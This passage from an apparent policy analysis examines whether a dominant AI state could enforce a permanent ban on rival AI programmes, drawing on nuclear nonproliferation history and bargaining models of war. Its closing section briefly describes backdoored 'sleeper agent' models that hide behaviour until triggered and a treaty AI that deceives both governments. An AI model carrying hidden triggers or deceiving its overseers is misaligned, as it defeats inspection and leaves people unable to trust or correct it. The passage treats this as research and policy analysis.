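The dominant state could instead lower the legal limits as algorithms improve. Governments could revise MIRI's thresholds after the agreement took effect. But if the limit of 16 H100s had to shrink as fast as the compute requirement, a single H100 would exceed it after about two and a half years at 3x a year, about a year and a half at 6x, and about eight months at 60x. Inspectors would then have to monitor universities, hospitals and small firms, and eventually ordinary computers.

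*Introducing Plan A* accepts that agreements between distrustful states become impossible once academic hardware can train a dangerous AI, since anyone could hide a few machines. Keeping such training out of reach of that hardware might require authoritarian measures or slower economic growth. The paper instead favors using the time that monitoring provides, perhaps a decade or two, to make AI safe. A state that wanted to stay dominant for centuries could not rely on that solution unless the safe AI also protected its position.

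The dominant state could also let old capabilities spread and stay well ahead of them. By the time a covert programme reproduces today's best AI, the dominant state may have something much stronger. The compute used for the most notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. If the dominant state's compute grew at that rate for three years, a hidden cluster that started with 1/100 as much and stayed the same size would end up with about 1/7,000 as much. Both sides would also benefit from better algorithms.

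Staying ahead would protect the state against a rival that needs to match its power, but not against one that needs only a fixed capability, such as the ability to design a new pathogen or build an AI that escapes control. It would also require the state to keep developing more powerful AI, which it might lose control of. The MIRI draft would rule this out because of that risk.

### Monitoring with and without consent

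The MIRI draft and *AI 2040* both assume that the United States and China want the system to work. In the draft, the two countries lead a coalition, and each can independently verify the other's compliance. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

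A willing government can open its sites, hand over sales records and use its own police to search for missing chips. Kokotajlo therefore thinks it matters more for Beijing to know where China's chips are than for Washington to know. If China has lost track of its chips, it can't prove that it has no covert programme, even if it has none. He also prefers a continuous public record of training work to monthly visits by auditors, because a company could do a lot between visits.

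A government that accepts monitoring only under threat has less reason to help inspectors. It may supply a covert programme with electricity, guards and false paperwork. It may also fear that inspectors are choosing targets for an attack, as the Soviet Union could have feared in 1946. The dominant state would be unlikely to publish its own research or let its rivals inspect its data centres, so they could not check whether it was building something to use against them.

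The dominant state could also rely on chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a code. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China each issue the codes for the other's new chips. A dominant state could instead control all the codes itself. This would give it great power over countries that buy American chips, but much less over China, the rival it would most need to watch, because China designs and makes its own. To gain similar control over China, the state would also need access to Chinese factories.

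*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares an agreed halt with a national project in which the United States seeks control over all AI development. It rates the risks of war, loss of control and harmful lock-in as high under the national project. Under the halt, it rates the risk of lock-in as medium and the other two as low. Barnett and Scher both work for MIRI, which favours a halt, and the ratings are their own judgments. The difference in the risk of war is still plausible, because if a rival rejects inspection, the dominant state must either use force or go without knowing what the rival is doing.

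A state that wants to stay dominant, however, may be unable to get its rivals to consent to monitoring. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Beijing would see an agreement that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment through technology rather than arms control. The concessions that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are also the ones Washington is most likely to reject, and better inspection equipment would not resolve their disagreement over who should be ahead.

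The value of consent to monitoring depends on how quickly algorithms improve, because faster improvement shortens the time a covert programme needs. Suppose that cooperation raises the chance of finding such a programme from 20% to 50% a year. If the programme needs 4.2 years, its chance of staying hidden falls from 39% to 5%. If it needs only 1.1 years, the chance falls from 78% to 46%, so even a cooperative system would miss almost half of such programmes.

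## Could rival AI programmes be banned for ever?

To enforce a ban, a dominant state would have to stop covert AI programmes as well as find them. It would have to act before breakout, the point at which a programme becomes too strong to stop easily, and succeed every time. Its options range from withholding chips to disarming the offender by force. Governments have tried close equivalents of most of these against nuclear weapons programmes, and those efforts are the best available evidence of how such a ban would work.

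### From withheld chips to disarmament

The mildest measure is to withhold AI chips and the machines that make them. The dominant state needs cooperation from the few countries that supply them, and customs officers who can catch smugglers. Withholding new chips doesn't remove those a rival already owns. Barnett and Scher ask whether export controls also do harm. A shortage may push Chinese developers to find more efficient algorithms, foreign customers may switch to Chinese chips, and China has more reason to build its own complete supply chain. The last possibility matters most for a permanent ban, because export controls stop working once the rival can supply itself.

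Sanctions work best on a country that depends on trade with those imposing them. Sanctions on oil and banking helped to bring Iran to a nuclear agreement in 2015. North Korea has faced United Nations sanctions since its first nuclear test in 2006, but has carried out five more. Such failures are easier to see than successes, because when the threat of sanctions works, none are imposed. But China is the largest trading partner of more than 100 countries, and few of them could afford to stop trading with it for decades.

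Cyber sabotage can be cheaper and easier to deny. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. To hold a programme where it is, saboteurs must cause twelve months of delay every year. If each attack delays the programme by four months, they need three successful attacks a year, and the victim learns from each one. Barnett and Scher add that the target's security must keep terrorists out while still letting a rival government in.

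An air strike needs an exact location, weapons that can reach it and a government prepared for retaliation. AI hardware is a better target than uranium in that it is harder to move. The covert Chinese cluster in the scenario *AI 2040* has about 500,000 chips, which would fill 62,500 servers weighing roughly 8,000 tonnes in total, too much to move overnight. However, a copy of the trained model would fit on a few disks, and the surviving engineers would still know how to build another.

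Disarmament means removing a capability and making sure it stays removed, which requires the target's consent or defeat. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme, and Iraq never rebuilt it. The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men in 1919, but Germany evaded the limits in secret and openly rejected them in 1935. Britain and France knew of the violations but did not use force to stop them. Libya gave up its nuclear equipment in 2003, and eight years later rebels with NATO air support killed its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons.

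### How well did the nuclear ban work?

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that between 15 and 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than 30 countries have explored the option, but only nine have nuclear weapons now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a few bombs and then dismantled them. The main legal barrier is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Its members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

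Four countries have built their first nuclear bomb since 1970: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. That is far fewer than Kennedy feared, but four in 56 years is still a hazard rate of about 7% a year. At that rate, an order that a single breakout could end would have less than one chance in a thousand of lasting a century. Only North Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty before building a bomb. If we count it alone, the rate falls to about 1.8% a year and the chance of lasting a century rises to 17%.

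These rates are rough, and a rival's first powerful AI might not end the order if the leader stayed far ahead. Many countries never wanted nuclear weapons, whereas nearly every large country wants advanced AI.

Inspectors can miss a large secret weapons programme, as they did in Iraq. Iraq belonged to the treaty, and in the 1980s the IAEA regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared at its Tuwaitha research centre. After the 1991 war, inspectors discovered that thousands of people had been working on a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly in other buildings on the same site. The IAEA then sought wider powers to look for undeclared work. In 2003 the United States made the opposite mistake when it invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that no longer existed, although inspectors had found no sign that the nuclear one had resumed.

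In 1992 inspectors found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. The Clinton administration considered bombing the Yongbyon nuclear complex in 1994, but it feared a war in which North Korean artillery would shell Seoul. A deal froze the plutonium plant until late 2002, but the deal collapsed after American officials accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb in October 2006. Other governments had years of warning, but none would accept the consequences of stopping it.

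Enforcement can continue after a country has built its first bomb. *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), a collection of reviews by scholars of nuclear history, discusses research on how Washington, having failed to stop the Israeli, South African and Pakistani programmes, pressed those countries to hide their weapons and not to test them. This fallback would be less useful for AI, because an AI can carry on with research while hidden, whereas a bomb does nothing until someone uses it.

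### What strikes have achieved

| Target and attacker | Immediate result | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 (Israel) | Wrecked the Osirak reactor before it began operating | Iraq expanded its weapons effort in secret until 1991 |
| Syria, 2007 (Israel) | Destroyed a nearly finished reactor | Syria cleared the site; no known attempt to rebuild |
| Iran, 2025 (Israel and the United States) | Destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants | Iran shut inspectors out of the bombed sites; its enriched uranium is unaccounted for |

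The Syrian strike was the most successful, perhaps partly because both sides kept quiet. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, and Israel did not officially admit the attack until 2018. Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that a government caught breaking the rules gives way more readily if it can deny that it ever broke them. Technology with peaceful uses makes the denial believable. This should help with AI, since a government could close a forbidden project and claim that it had only ever run an ordinary data centre. The same ambiguity would make it harder for the dominant state to justify a strike to others. Civil war broke out in Syria in 2011, so the country's restraint may owe little to how Israel handled the strike.

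Iran is the most important recent case, and it is unresolved. The strikes of June 2025 did severe damage, but Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, in The Business Times, puts the missing stock at 440.9 kg. That would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, by the IAEA's usual yardstick of about 42 kg per bomb. Inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost daily before the strikes, but in the three months before the IAEA's November 2026 report they could visit only the Bushehr power plant.

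Iran also has a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which it declared the day before the 2025 war began. i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran’s Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026) reports that inspectors have never seen it or verified its exact location. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026, and the heaviest fighting wound down in April. President Trump has since repeatedly threatened to strike another site, Pickaxe Mountain, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026). In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

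The attacks may also have made Iran keener to have a bomb. They killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*, citing the New York Times, reports that American intelligence agencies think his son and successor wants a bomb more than he did. Iran's foreign minister says the official policy has not changed. According to Shafaq News' *Iranian general*, he also acknowledges that those who want to change it believe it failed to protect the country's nuclear sites.

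Iran has lost its main plants and has no known bomb, which supporters of the strikes can rightly call a gain, but the attackers now know less about what remains. The 2015 agreement, while it worked, capped Iran's uranium enrichment at 3.67% and kept it under inspection. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60%, not far below the 90% that a bomb needs.

An enforcer also has to decide when to strike. Bas and Coe, two political scientists, model a state that watches another's nuclear programme with imperfect information. If the two states can't make a deal, the watching state waits until a bomb seems imminent and then attacks. Chance determines when the programme advances and when the watching state finds out, so it is sometimes surprised by a bomb and sometimes goes to war by mistake.

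Mistakes can be common even when intelligence is good. Suppose a dominant state suspects 20 AI programmes, of which two are dangerous, and its analysts judge each programme correctly 90% of the time. On average, they will identify 1.8 dangerous programmes and wrongly accuse 1.8 harmless ones, so half of the resulting strikes would hit harmless programmes. Waiting for better evidence would reduce these errors, but a covert AI programme might become unstoppable within a few months of coming under suspicion.

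### Offenders with nuclear weapons

Unlike Iraq, Syria and Iran, China could respond to an attack with nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear plants in 1963 and 1964, before China had a bomb. It sounded out the Soviet Union about acting together, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest. American leaders held back, even though an attack then would have been far less dangerous than one today, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

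Nuclear weapons don't deter every attack. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed several Russian bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not use any in response. A nuclear power might also accept the loss of a data centre. It would be less likely to accept a permanent ban, because the dominant state would have to repeat the attack whenever the rival rebuilt.

Even a small risk of nuclear war adds up over repeated strikes. If each strike on a nuclear power had a 2% chance of starting a nuclear war, and the dominant state struck once every five years, the chance of such a war within a century would be about 33%. To keep the risk from these strikes at 0.1% a year, it could strike only once every 20 years. The 2% is a guess, but to enforce a ban for centuries the dominant state would need either a much lower risk per strike or a rival that seldom tested the ban. A reliable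 defence against nuclear weapons would change this calculation, but whether AI can provide one is disputed.

### The superpowers as a cartel

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the nuclear ban held as well as it did because the United States and the Soviet Union worked together like firms in a cartel. Each had seen new nuclear powers disrupt its alliances, as France did in the West and China in the East. By colluding, they could share the burden of enforcement, and neither could exploit the other by letting its own allies build bombs while restraining the other's.

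The cartel had the means to coerce only a few countries. Most had to comply voluntarily, under what Coe and Vaynman call a grand bargain. Hal Brands, in Maddux's collection, stresses that a country gives up the bomb more readily if it expects the great powers to restrain its neighbours too. Coe and Vaynman support their account with records of the treaty's negotiation and data on how the superpowers reacted to countries that refused to join or broke the rules. They conclude that the regime prevented substantial proliferation, which earlier studies had doubted.

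Leopoldo Nuti, a historian in the same collection, thinks they neglect the wider Cold War. In his view, the superpowers reached agreement because each could destroy the other, and Moscow worried above all about West Germany getting nuclear weapons. He thinks nonproliferation was set aside when it clashed with larger strategic aims. Pakistan fits his view, because the Carter administration objected to its nuclear programme but dropped the objection when it needed Pakistan for other purposes.

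Both accounts suggest that a state would struggle to enforce an AI ban alone. If Coe and Vaynman are right, it would have no partner to help enforce the ban, and China and Russia would go from enforcers to targets. Suppose 30 countries could build a dangerous AI and the dominant state could coerce three at a time. The other 27, or 90%, would have to comply willingly. If only 70% of the 30 did, the state would face nine offenders at once. If Nuti is right, cooperation grew out of mutual vulnerability, which dominance is meant to remove.

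A lone enforcer would not need to negotiate with a partner before acting, and no rival superpower could protect an offender. AI might also let it coerce many more than three countries at a time. But it would still be tempted to make exceptions for useful allies, as Washington was with Pakistan.

Nuclear cooperation between the superpowers has already weakened. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) warns of a three-way nuclear arms race between the United States, China and Russia, but argues that cooperation still serves all three.

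The NPT's members meet every five years or so to review the treaty. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as did those of 2015 and 2022. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), a major obstacle was the draft's statement that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference's president called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

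That may be too gloomy, since the treaty remains in force and no new country has tested a bomb since 2006. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames each of the three failures on a single regional dispute and thinks review conferences should not focus on such disputes. But diplomats may gradually stop mentioning a violation that nobody can reverse. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that later conference drafts dropped the concern about North Korea's weapons altogether.

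### A list that keeps growing

A ban on today's most dangerous AI would eventually not be enough, because new technologies would create new dangers, some of them discovered by the dominant state's own AI. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom uses this risk to argue for much stronger policing and global governance.

He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, meaning beneficial, but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will eventually acquire capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can do little to prevent crimes before they happen, the world can do little to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation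 he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

The kind of policing required depends on the danger:

- "Easy nukes" would let small groups cause mass destruction, as if anyone could make a nuclear explosion from simple materials. Preventing this takes close policing of individuals.
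- A "safe first strike" would tempt powerful states to attack first.
- "Worse global warming" would arise if a great many people each had reason to do a little damage.
- "Surprising strangelets" are hidden risks, such as an experiment that unexpectedly destroys the world.

A dominant state could address the second and third dangers by controlling other governments and coordinating their policies. The first is much harder to address. If one person in a million wanted to cause a catastrophe, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world, and police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight. Bostrom thinks prevention might require mass surveillance in extreme cases.

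The growing list also makes the ban harder to sustain. Suppose each forbidden technology has a 0.1% chance per year of escaping control, and a single escape ends the order. The next table compares a ban on one technology with a ban that starts with one and adds another every ten years.

| Years | Chance that a ban on one technology holds | Chance that the growing ban holds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 86% |
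| 100 | 90% | 58% |
| 200 | 82% | 12% |
| 300 | 74% | 1% |

To avoid this decline, the state would have to get better at enforcing every ban as it added new ones. Its AI might make that possible. Some dangers may also disappear when people invent defences against them, and the supply of black balls may run out, or there may be none. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. He also recommends a less drastic policy of speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones.

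His critics worry about the dangers of such policing. The journalist Kelsey Piper doubts that universal surveillance would end selective law enforcement or stop governments from criminalising legitimate conduct. The economist Robin Hanson fears that strong global governance would create a single point of failure and weaken competition between political systems. A police force able to prevent every catastrophe could also cause one, though these objections don't show that the world is safe without it.

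### The burden of permanent policing

Barnett and Scher list seven ways in which an American national project to control all AI development could fail: too small a lead, the spread of dangerous capabilities, war, limits in hardware or software, AI that doesn't share human aims, an advantage that turns out not to be decisive, and a failure of government. Even a 90% chance of avoiding each failure would leave only a 48% chance of avoiding all seven, if the failures were independent. They do, however, rate the risk of terrorists or other malicious actors misusing AI as low, because a single project can keep dangerous systems from spreading.

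A state that won the AI race would still have to police rival programmes. Barnett and Scher ask how little intervention in other countries would be enough to keep the world stable, and give AI-enabled surveillance as an example. They say a successful project could leave the question to its superintelligent AI. Branwen's objection applies here too, because good advice is useless to a government that won't carry it out. Barnett and Scher also warn that the necessary measures might be too invasive to be politically possible, or that fear of abuse might stop the government from using its AI at all.

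They also ask whether the project could enforce its position without violence. It might demonstrate its capabilities, promise credibly not to attack, share the benefits of AI or convince other governments that uncontrolled AI threatens them as well. But a government convinced of that threat would have reason to ask why the ban exempted the dominant state.

Coercion can weaken the monitoring that a ban depends on. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) starts from the puzzle that rivals keep arming although they could avoid the expense by negotiating. Iran's case suggests one reason. In November 2026 it argued that it need not accept full inspections while the United States threatened to attack it. It also accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. Whether or not that is true, a government that expects an attack has good reason to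 hide the targets. A dominant state that harshly punished violations of an AI ban might therefore detect fewer of them.

A ban could depend less on inspectors if rivals needed longer to break out of it. Barnett and Scher suggest that dismantling the supply chain for AI chips is one way to achieve this. An offender would then have to rebuild factories before it could train anything, which would take years and be difficult to hide. They also argue that better algorithms might not defeat a long ban, because new ideas may become harder to find and human researchers may be unable to discover the important ones without advanced AI.

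If the dominant state dismantled every chip factory, including its own, it would eventually lose its lead as its chips wore out. If it kept its own, it would have to prevent the rest of the world from making a basic industrial product for as long as the ban lasted. The ban might exempt chips for phones, cars and hospitals, but every exemption would preserve some of the skills and machines that a covert AI programme needs.

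## What settlement would other states accept?

A ban on rival AI would take much less force if other governments had agreed to it. They would want something in return, and they would have to trust the dominant state to keep providing it when nobody could force the state to. People in the American AI industry have suggested what the United States could offer, but they have said less about why other governments should trust it to keep its word.

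### The offers so far

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, contains the most explicit offer. Once the United States is clearly going to win the race to superintelligence, he wants it to offer China and other adversaries a deal. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of the technology. In return, they would accept safety rules and a nonproliferation regime. Aschenbrenner expects them to agree because they will know they can't win. He also hopes the offer will dissuade them from a last attempt to sabotage Western AI projects.

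Aschenbrenner's model is the nuclear bargain, in which countries gave up the bomb in return for help with civilian nuclear technology, backed by American military power. He calls this the only path shown to work. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the Soviet Union and China keep their bombs, whereas his deal would ask China to give up the technology he expects to decide who holds power.

Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty before that point would be unstable. In the 1980s the superpowers could safely cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so a state that cheated by building more would have gained little. In a world without nuclear weapons, a state that cheated by building a few would have overwhelmed everyone else. He thinks AI resembles the second case, because a lead of a few months might be decisive.

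The same reasoning makes the offer Aschenbrenner proposes hard to time. He predicts that states will be strongly tempted to disable each other's computing clusters before one of them gains a permanent lead, and the United States would be making its offer during that period. If it waited until it was safe from attack, other states would have only its goodwill to rely on, and Aschenbrenner himself writes that anyone with superintelligence would find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition.

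Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed an "entente" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, slow its adversaries' access to them, and use AI to gain military superiority. It would then share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in return for their support in promoting democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that spread civilian nuclear technology. Countries that held out would become isolated and would eventually do better by joining than by competing.

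The Chinese Communist Party would lose more under the entente than under Aschenbrenner's deal. Aschenbrenner promises to leave the party's rule alone, whereas Amodei's coalition exists partly to spread a rival system of government. Smaller countries might prefer the entente, because they would receive benefits while the coalition still needed their support.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, says democracies would use a lead of 12 to 24 months to write the rules for AI, and that the lead would give Washington more leverage over Beijing on AI governance, trade and strategic competition. Anthropic calls a lead a prerequisite for "favorable terms" with authoritarian states, but does not set out the terms. In its preferred scenario, China gets each major new capability a year or two late, and its AI companies sell mainly to a small group of autocracies. Beijing seems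 unlikely to regard that as a settlement. Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competition, although that doesn't make its argument wrong.

The company expects a continuing contest for advantage, not a race with a finish line. If so, the moment Aschenbrenner's plan depends on, when one side has clearly won and can dictate lasting terms, may never come.

### What the terms would have to cover

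A full settlement would have to deal with at least five matters.

| Matter | What other states would probably want | Why the dominant state might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | A list of matters in which it will not interfere | Inspectors need access, and almost every industry may use AI |
| Security | Protection from attack, and the right to keep their nuclear weapons | It would have to forgo weapons that could defeat theirs |
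| Wealth | A fixed share of the income from AI | Its own voters and companies would want the money |
| Access to AI | Systems that they can run on their own soil | They could copy or misuse them |
| Complaints and revision | An independent judge, and fixed dates for new talks | It would have to obey rulings against itself |

Wealth may be the easiest issue to settle. Countries other than the United States now produce about 74% of world output at market exchange rates. If AI made world output ten times as large and these countries received only 20% of it, they would still be 2.7 times as rich as they are now. Security does not work this way, because how well a country's weapons protect it depends on the weapons its rivals have.

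Access to AI is a more difficult issue. If a country uses AI that runs in American data centres, Washington can cut it off. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that after his trip to Asia in November 2026, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad and announced penalties for those that try. Such a policy would reassure Americans who worry about theft but make foreign customers more dependent on American goodwill.

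Many countries are avoiding choosing between the United States and China. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, counts 26 signatories to Pax Silica, a non-binding American-led declaration on AI supply chains. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization has 37 members. Kazakhstan has joined both. Days after Australia and Singapore signed a new Pax Silica declaration, Australia agreed to an AI dialogue with China, and Singapore's prime minister spoke of working with China on AI in healthcare and manufacturing.

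Such hedging is a problem for the entente, which relies on holdouts becoming isolated. Countries with two suppliers can use each to get better terms from the other, and they would lose that bargaining power if the United States became dominant. Even friendly governments therefore have some reason to keep a Chinese alternative available.

### Promises that the winner can break

War harms both sides, so they should both prefer a bargain that gives each about what it could expect to win by fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) therefore argues that war can't be explained just by saying that nothing stops states from using force. One of his own explanations is the commitment problem. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes this problem between a rising state and a declining one. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit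 its future strength, and the declining state would like to believe it, but both know the promise won't bind the rising state once it is dominant.

The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) shows when this leads to war. In a simplified version of his model, a leader and a rival divide a prize worth 1 every year. The rival can fight now and expect to win a share p₁ of the prize for good, or fight next year, when the leader is stronger, and expect only p₂. War costs c, and d is the weight that the rival gives to next year compared with this one. It fights now if

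p₁/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d[p₂/(1 − d) − c]

The left side is the value to the rival of fighting now. The right side is the value of peace, in which the leader gives the rival the whole prize for a year, the most it can offer, and the rival then gets only what it could have won by fighting later. With d = 0.9, the entire prize for all time is worth 10. If c = 1 and p₁ = 0.5, war now is worth 4. The rival fights if p₂ is 0.1, because peace is then worth only 1, but not if p₂ is 0.45, because peace is then worth 4.15.

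The break-even point is about 0.43, so in this version a loss of only seven percentage points is enough to cause a war. But the leader may be able to offer more. In Powell's own version, it can credibly promise the rival everything except what the leader could secure for itself by fighting. The value of peace then rises to 2.8 when p₂ is 0.1, which is still too low to prevent war, and to 5.95 when p₂ is 0.45. The break-even point falls to about 0.23, so the rival will accept a much larger loss of power if it can count on the leader to pass on what both save by avoiding war.

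How much war destroys matters just as much. When states care greatly about the future, Powell finds that the declining side fights if (p₁ − p₂)(1 − f) > f, where f is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys 20%, a shift of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. If it destroys half, no shift is large enough. A nuclear war could easily destroy more than half, so nuclear weapons may keep the peace while power shifts. If the rival thinks sabotaging data centres would destroy only 5% of the prize, a shift of little more than five points is enough for it to attack.

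These results assume that power shifts only once. The dissertation *Commitment and conflict* models shifts that take many periods and finds that even relatively slow ones can cause preventive war. A fall to 0.45 is therefore less reassuring if the rival expects to fall further every year.

Powell argues that states can reach a deal even over a prize that can't be divided, as supremacy might be. Two states with equal chances of winning a war could toss a coin for the prize and avoid the destruction of fighting. But the loser would have to accept the result, so this too is a commitment problem.

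Concessions can also make the next demand harder to resist, another of Fearon's commitment problems. In October 1938 Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland, where it had built its border fortifications, and less than six months later Germany occupied Prague. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil, although Moscow had kept control of the launch codes. In return it received security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, but Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. A government that dismantled its AI programme under a settlement would similarly lose its best means of enforcing the other terms.

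*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum essay, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. It argues that a country that develops superintelligence alone will more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage, after which no one could enforce its earlier promises. It adds that other countries might gladly accept superintelligence in American hands if they could be sure of their independence and a share of the wealth.

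To see how sure other states would have to be that the leader will keep its promise, we can use the same numbers, with p₂ at 0.1, and assume the leader offers the rival a fixed share of the prize every year from next year on. If the leader breaks the promise at once, the rival gets nothing, because the damage it would suffer in a late war would equal what it could expect to win.

| Share promised each year | Lowest chance of the promise being kept that the rival would accept |
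|---|---|
| 60% | 56% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 40% | 83% |
| 30% | No chance is high enough |

A generous leader therefore needs less trust. If the leader might instead break its word in any year, a rival with a 50% share would accept a risk of up to about 4.8% a year. At that rate, the promise would have less than a 1% chance of lasting a century. States may accept a settlement they don't expect to last because they give less weight to the distant future. Their agreement is therefore only weak evidence that the order will endure. The yearly risk also has to include the effect of American elections, since a later government can abandon what an earlier one signed.

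### Institutions that restrain the winner

In *After Victory* (2001), Ikenberry studies the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945, and the one after the Cold War, to ask how the winners made their power acceptable to other states. A victorious state can dominate the others, withdraw, or use its temporary strength to build an order that lasts. To build such an order, it joins institutions that limit its use of power and give weaker states a voice, and in return those states accept its leadership. It loses some freedom while it is strong, but it spends less on making others obey, and the rules still favour it after its strength declines.

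Weaker states have some reason to believe in this restraint if the leading state is a democracy. They can watch its decisions take shape, lobby its legislature and find allies among its politicians. Institutions also make it slower and harder to go back on a promise. After 1945 the United States stationed troops in Europe and tied their command to that of its allies through NATO. It also helped create the International Monetary Fund, where every member has a vote. But the fund's most important decisions need 85% of the votes, and the United States has about 16%, so it can block them on its own.

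The record only partly supports Ikenberry's theory. Western Europe and Japan remained American allies long after they had recovered, as the theory would predict. But in 1971 the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold without consulting the foreign governments that held them, and in 2003 it invaded Iraq without the Security Council's approval. Its allies protested but could not stop it. These allies had also accepted American leadership while they feared the Soviet Union, which stayed outside the bargain. China's position in an AI settlement would be closer to the Soviet Union's than to France's or Japan's.

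Dominance in AI would also weaken the leader's motives for restraint. In Ikenberry's account, the winner limits its own power partly because it expects to grow weaker, so a state that thought its lead was permanent would have less reason to do the same. If AI made enforcement easier, the leader would also gain less from winning other states' consent. A leader is more likely to show restraint when it doesn't know how long its lead will last, which is a reason to negotiate early. The present American government seems unlikely to do so through a strong international body. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

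Mutual dependence could support a settlement between states that don't much trust each other. As long as American chipmakers need minerals that China refines, Beijing can punish a broken promise by withholding them. But a government planning to break its word would first build its own refineries or find substitutes.

### AI systems that carry out agreements

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests building the restraint into the AI, so that a superintelligence would refuse to help its own country disempower other nations. This could bind even a leading state that no longer cared about its reputation, because its superiority would depend on that AI.

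The arrangement would have to be in place before the leader became dominant. The two governments would first agree on what the AI may and may not do. They would then train it together, or let each other's experts inspect the training. Afterwards, inspectors would check that the leader's data centres were running the agreed model and no unrestricted one. Some of the equipment proposed for monitoring rival programmes might work for these checks, if the leader let its rivals into its data centres.

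Even then, inspectors would struggle to tell what the model would do in an emergency. They can check that its weights match the agreed version, but nobody can yet predict everything a model will do from its weights. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well until a particular cue appeared, and standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. A government could train similar behaviour into the agreed model. The AI could also deceive both sides, as a treaty AI does in the scenario *AI 2027*.

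The agreement's wording would be just as hard to get right. A dominant state enforces its ban by threatening other countries' data centres, and an AI that refused to disempower anyone might refuse to help with that. If the agreement made an exception for enforcement, the rival would worry about how much it permitted. It might allow, for example, sanctions that ruin the economy of a country that rejects inspection.

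Somebody must also be able to change the system. If the dominant state can retrain it alone, the restraint lasts only as long as that state wants it to. If nobody can retrain it, neither state can fix mistakes in the original design. The two states could require joint consent for changes, but the rival would then have a veto over the dominant state's most important technology. That comes close to shared ownership, and few governments on the verge of winning would agree to it.

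A narrower use of AI looks more practical. An AI inspector could examine a secret military site, report only whether the site complied with the agreement, and then have its memory erased. Each side would still have to trust the inspector and the computer it ran on, but the inspector would not control anyone's weapons. The forum essay also expresses hope that AI will improve lie detection, so that leaders can prove they mean to keep a treaty. Even a perfect lie detector would reveal only what today's leaders intend. They may change their minds once they are stronger, and they can't guarantee what their successors will do.

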